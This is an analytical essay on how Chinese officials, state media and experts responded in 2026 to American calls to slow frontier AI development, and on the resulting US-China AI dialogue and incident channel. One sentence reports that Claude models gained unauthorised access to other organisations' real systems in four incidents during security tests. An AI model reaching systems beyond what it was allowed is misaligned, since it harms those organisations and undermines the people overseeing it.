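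The essay made its request to China at a bad time. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

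On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He added that everyone should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". In the published remarks, he did not say whether China would slow down, or on what terms.

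Later accounts made this reply sound more definite than it was. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American supremacy. That charge is much closer to a 13 September editorial in the Global Times, the Communist Party newspaper. The editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Such editorials are a guide to official opinion, but they don't commit the government to anything.

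The American government did not support a slowdown either. On 13 September Trump played down the idea of intervening to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead, Qi reported. China was therefore reacting to company executives whose government disagreed with them, whereas the nuclear invitation of 2019 and 2020, though vague, came from the president.

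Amodei combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls, so we can't tell from China's reaction which of the two it minded more. A government willing to accept an equal slowdown might still have rejected this package. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted China's access to compute at the same time.

### The September agreement and the missing November round

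Within about a week of Guo's reply, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the eighth round of their trade consultations, held in the United States just before Xi's state visit. China Daily reported the talks on 21 September in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong later called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had said in May that talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months later.

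During Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

McGuire had advised that any talks deal only with safety and exclude export controls, but the first dialogue was held within the trade consultations. In trade talks, China can raise chip controls without making them a condition for discussing safety, which may be one reason it was willing to attend. Neither government has published what the officials said, so it isn't known whether China raised chip controls.

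China made a notable concession by accepting the idea of a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Nine months earlier, the Pentagon had complained that China would not agree even to warnings of missile launches. China may have accepted partly because such a channel reveals little about how many chips a country has and doesn't stop either country from building more. But the same is largely true of launch warnings, so the improvement in relations during 2026 probably helped too.

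The two governments have agreed to create the channel but have not said publicly how it will work. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving one of its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

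On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during security tests, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The definitions would determine whether the United States had to report all such incidents to China or only those that caused damage there. A low threshold would expose a company's failures to a rival government, while a high one might leave the channel unused until a disaster.

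It is also unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on 24 November an article by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a rule about conduct, which both could adopt however large the gap between them.

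The status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear by early December, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at the November economic summit in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately, as they did that year over nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that they did.

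### The panel in Hong Kong

China's most direct rejection of pacing came from scientists and policy advisers. Several of them spoke at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays about slowing down. Kanchwala and Faisal both draw on the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". He opposed restricting progress over "one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety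 rules.

Gong had made a similar argument before the November essays, in an interview Caixin published in October. Its headline was that the greatest insecurity is not to develop. He argued that society could not demand absolute safety before moving forward, and that engineers should instead build ethical rules into their designs.

In the reported remarks, neither Gao nor Gong mentioned chip controls, so they seem to object to a general slowdown itself. That makes the panel better evidence than Guo's reply of how influential Chinese experts view pacing. It is much weaker evidence of the government's view, because Gao and Gong may influence policy but don't set it, and people at an academic forum can speak without bargaining in mind.

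Beijing also did little to publicise the dispute. Xinhua, the state news agency, left the remarks about slowing down out of its report on the forum. It quoted Harry Shum, chair of the host university's council, as saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. If China's leaders had wanted the panel to deliver their answer to Amodei, Xinhua would probably have repeated it.

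The moderator, Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government and heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua, was more cautious than Gao or Gong. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. *MAD problem* reports that in April, at an event in the US Capitol, Xue and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, had called for international efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. It also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" development.

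These statements make it hard to identify a single Chinese view. Xue and Yi addressed an American audience about a global effort, while Gao and Gong answered American executives who run China's main competitors. Still, China's government evidently tolerates some public discussion of slowing down.

### Fu Cong's argument and the new one

In September, the Global Times published the bluntest version of the Chinese case against pacing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that when you are ahead and find it harder to stay there, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma predicted that no American company would really slow down. That was too sweeping, because by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run and Altman had said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

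Ma's complaint resembles Fu's in some ways and reverses it in others.

| | Fu Cong on nuclear talks, 2020 | Chinese experts and state media on AI pacing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American motive | Escaping New START and seeking superiority | Containing China and protecting American companies |
| Size of the gap | So large that talks would be unfair | So small that Americans are nervous |
| Who should move first | The United States, by cutting to China's level | No demand for an American cut |
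| China's own goal | Never to reach the American level | Progress that the United States cannot constrain |
| Locking in an advantage | No complaint | An explicit complaint |
| What China would discuss | Strategic stability and nuclear risks | AI risks and accidents |

Both arguments start from suspicion. Fu called the nuclear invitation a ploy, and a Global Times investigation, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (18 September 2026), said that the executives' real motive was to keep their market dominance. It pointed out that their companies were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. This expansion gives competitors a good reason to wait for proof, though it doesn't prove that the executives are lying about the danger.

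The largest difference is that Fu said China was too far behind for talks to be fair, while the experts quoted in September said it was catching up. They said this was why Americans had begun to talk about slowing down. If Chinese leaders also believe China is catching up, they would probably refuse a freeze, because it would stop China from closing the gap. But state newspapers have their own reasons for saying that China is catching up, and several forecasters now expect the American lead to grow.

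The experts also openly made the argument that Chinese officials avoided in 2020. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". China says it seeks only a minimum nuclear deterrent but has made no similar promise about AI, so its experts can say plainly that they don't want China to stay behind. Xin's statement is more direct support for the prediction that China would reject a freeze on AI than anything Fu said about warheads.

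Chinese experts also tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, or as *MAD problem* puts it, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". Unlike a cap on warheads, a cap on AI might make a country poorer. If Gao and Gong see AI this way, they would resist a general slowdown even if China were level with the United States. Their remarks are therefore not clear evidence that China refuses because it is behind.

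### The AI that China does want to restrict

On the weekend that Amodei published the September essay, China's minister of state security published an essay on the dangers of AI. It listed six main risks, including a threat to the country's political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The minister also called for China to speed up building a system to manage such risks.

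Someone who fears that AI will weaken the Communist Party's control doesn't necessarily want a treaty, because China can deal with much of that danger through its own laws, whatever American companies do. It already has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and in May it confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. Its AI safety governance framework is now in its third edition. These measures show that the government is willing to regulate AI companies, but not that it would accept a limit on how capable their models can be.

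Chinese companies have also been fairly lax about the most extreme risks. The documents DeepSeek published with its V4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards common in American laboratories. *MAD problem* suggests that Chinese developers may lack the time or money for these safeguards, or that their models may not yet be strong enough to need them. Neither explanation implies that China would object to safety rules once its models improved.

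Gao did support one kind of limit, restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Speaking to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai in August, Xue had similarly suggested technical red lines modelled on the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement. He said that people fully understand what nuclear weapons do, but that much about AI remains unknown.

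Such a red line would ban one type of system for both countries equally, while leaving both free to train larger models and buy more chips. It would hold back whichever country was closer to building the banned type, which at present is probably the United States. A country that is behind could accept the ban and still have a chance to catch up, much as China could sign the test ban and keep producing warheads.

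Gao's red line also overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that builds better AI. But a model might help design its successor without ever changing its own goals, so Gao's rule could permit much of the work that Amodei wants to slow. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to find out what a model might do, and Xue's warning implies that even its developers may not know.

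### Safety, distrust or a way to catch up

Tong Zhao, a specialist on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. *MAD problem*, which reports his view, links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century, which it says have made officials wary of deals that might slow China down or keep it in second place.

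Zhao's account fits the complaints about locking in an advantage very well, but it fits the test ban less well because China signed that treaty while far behind. Distrust of stronger countries may make China demand more in return for an agreement, but it may not always make China refuse one.

McGuire thinks China treats AI talks as a way to gain access to technology and close the gap. His main evidence is the Geneva talks. He considers three ways to change China's attitude: loosening the chip controls and hoping for good behaviour, waiting for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, or tightening the controls until China fears the American lead. He prefers the third, which he estimates could widen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

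The agreements of September 2026 are some evidence against this reading, though they don't refute it. China accepted a dialogue about risks and a channel for accidents while chip controls were still in force, and neither announcement mentioned relaxing them in return. That position is softer than the one American officials described in Geneva. But China gave up little by agreeing to talk, and it may have hoped to win concessions on chips elsewhere in the trade negotiations. Gao also said in Hong Kong that cooperation would speed up AI progress, which suggests he saw it partly as a way to advance.

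If Chinese officials distrust agreements with a superior power, as Zhao argues, a larger American lead in AI should make them more suspicious. McGuire's argument seems to imply the opposite, that a larger lead would make them want limits on American AI badly enough to negotiate.

Events in spring 2026 give McGuire's forecast some support. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and China's state media, after some scepticism, acknowledged its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". A month later China agreed to the dialogue. On the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay that cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI risks had become a global issue. But Trump and Xi had already promised to work together on AI the previous October, and relations were improving for other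 reasons. China also agreed only to talk, whereas McGuire's forecast is about limits.

A more hopeful reading is that China and the United States disagree about the general speed of AI development but share several narrower worries. Much of the Hong Kong discussion was about self-improving AI, which is also Amodei's biggest worry. Gong wanted mandatory reporting of AI accidents, and the panellists saw room for the two governments to cooperate on safety. In May, Xiao and Cai had proposed detailed work on testing and crisis warnings. These proposals are specific enough to take seriously, but nearly all of them come from academics.

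Some Americans doubt that China means what it says about AI safety. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, suggests that its stated concerns are for show and meant "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats also complain that China uses talks as leverage in other disputes. China broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and later broke off nuclear talks over American arms for the island. It could also break off AI talks over a dispute unrelated to AI or to which country is behind in developing it.

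The incident channel should provide some early evidence about these readings. Gong has suggested that the two countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Neither would have to give up any computing power to do this. If China refused even this until the United States relaxed its chip controls, McGuire's reading would look much stronger. It would be hard to argue that China only wanted chips if it reported a serious failure in one of its own models while the controls remained.
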